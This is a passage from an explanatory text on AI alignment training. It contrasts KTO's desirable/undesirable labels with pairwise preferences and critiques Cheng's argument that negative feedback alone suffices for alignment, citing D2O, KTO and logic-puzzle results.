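With KTO, an annotator can mark both rice answers as undesirable and both birthday messages as desirable, without choosing between them. The labels record whether each answer is desirable, but not which of two desirable answers is better, so a model can't learn finer distinctions from them.

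Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, cites D2O, KTO and the mathematics results as evidence that negative feedback is better in principle. Cheng argues that errors, such as a false fact or a broken format, are separate and checkable, while what counts as "better" depends on the reader and the situation. On this view, enough prohibitions would leave only acceptable answers.

The cited methods support this claim less well than Cheng suggests, because D2O relies on instructions that describe good behaviour and KTO normally uses desirable responses too. Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles are a direct counterexample, because every error in them can be checked, yet negative feedback alone taught the model nothing. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone, the qualities on which two good birthday messages differ, may need positive preferences.
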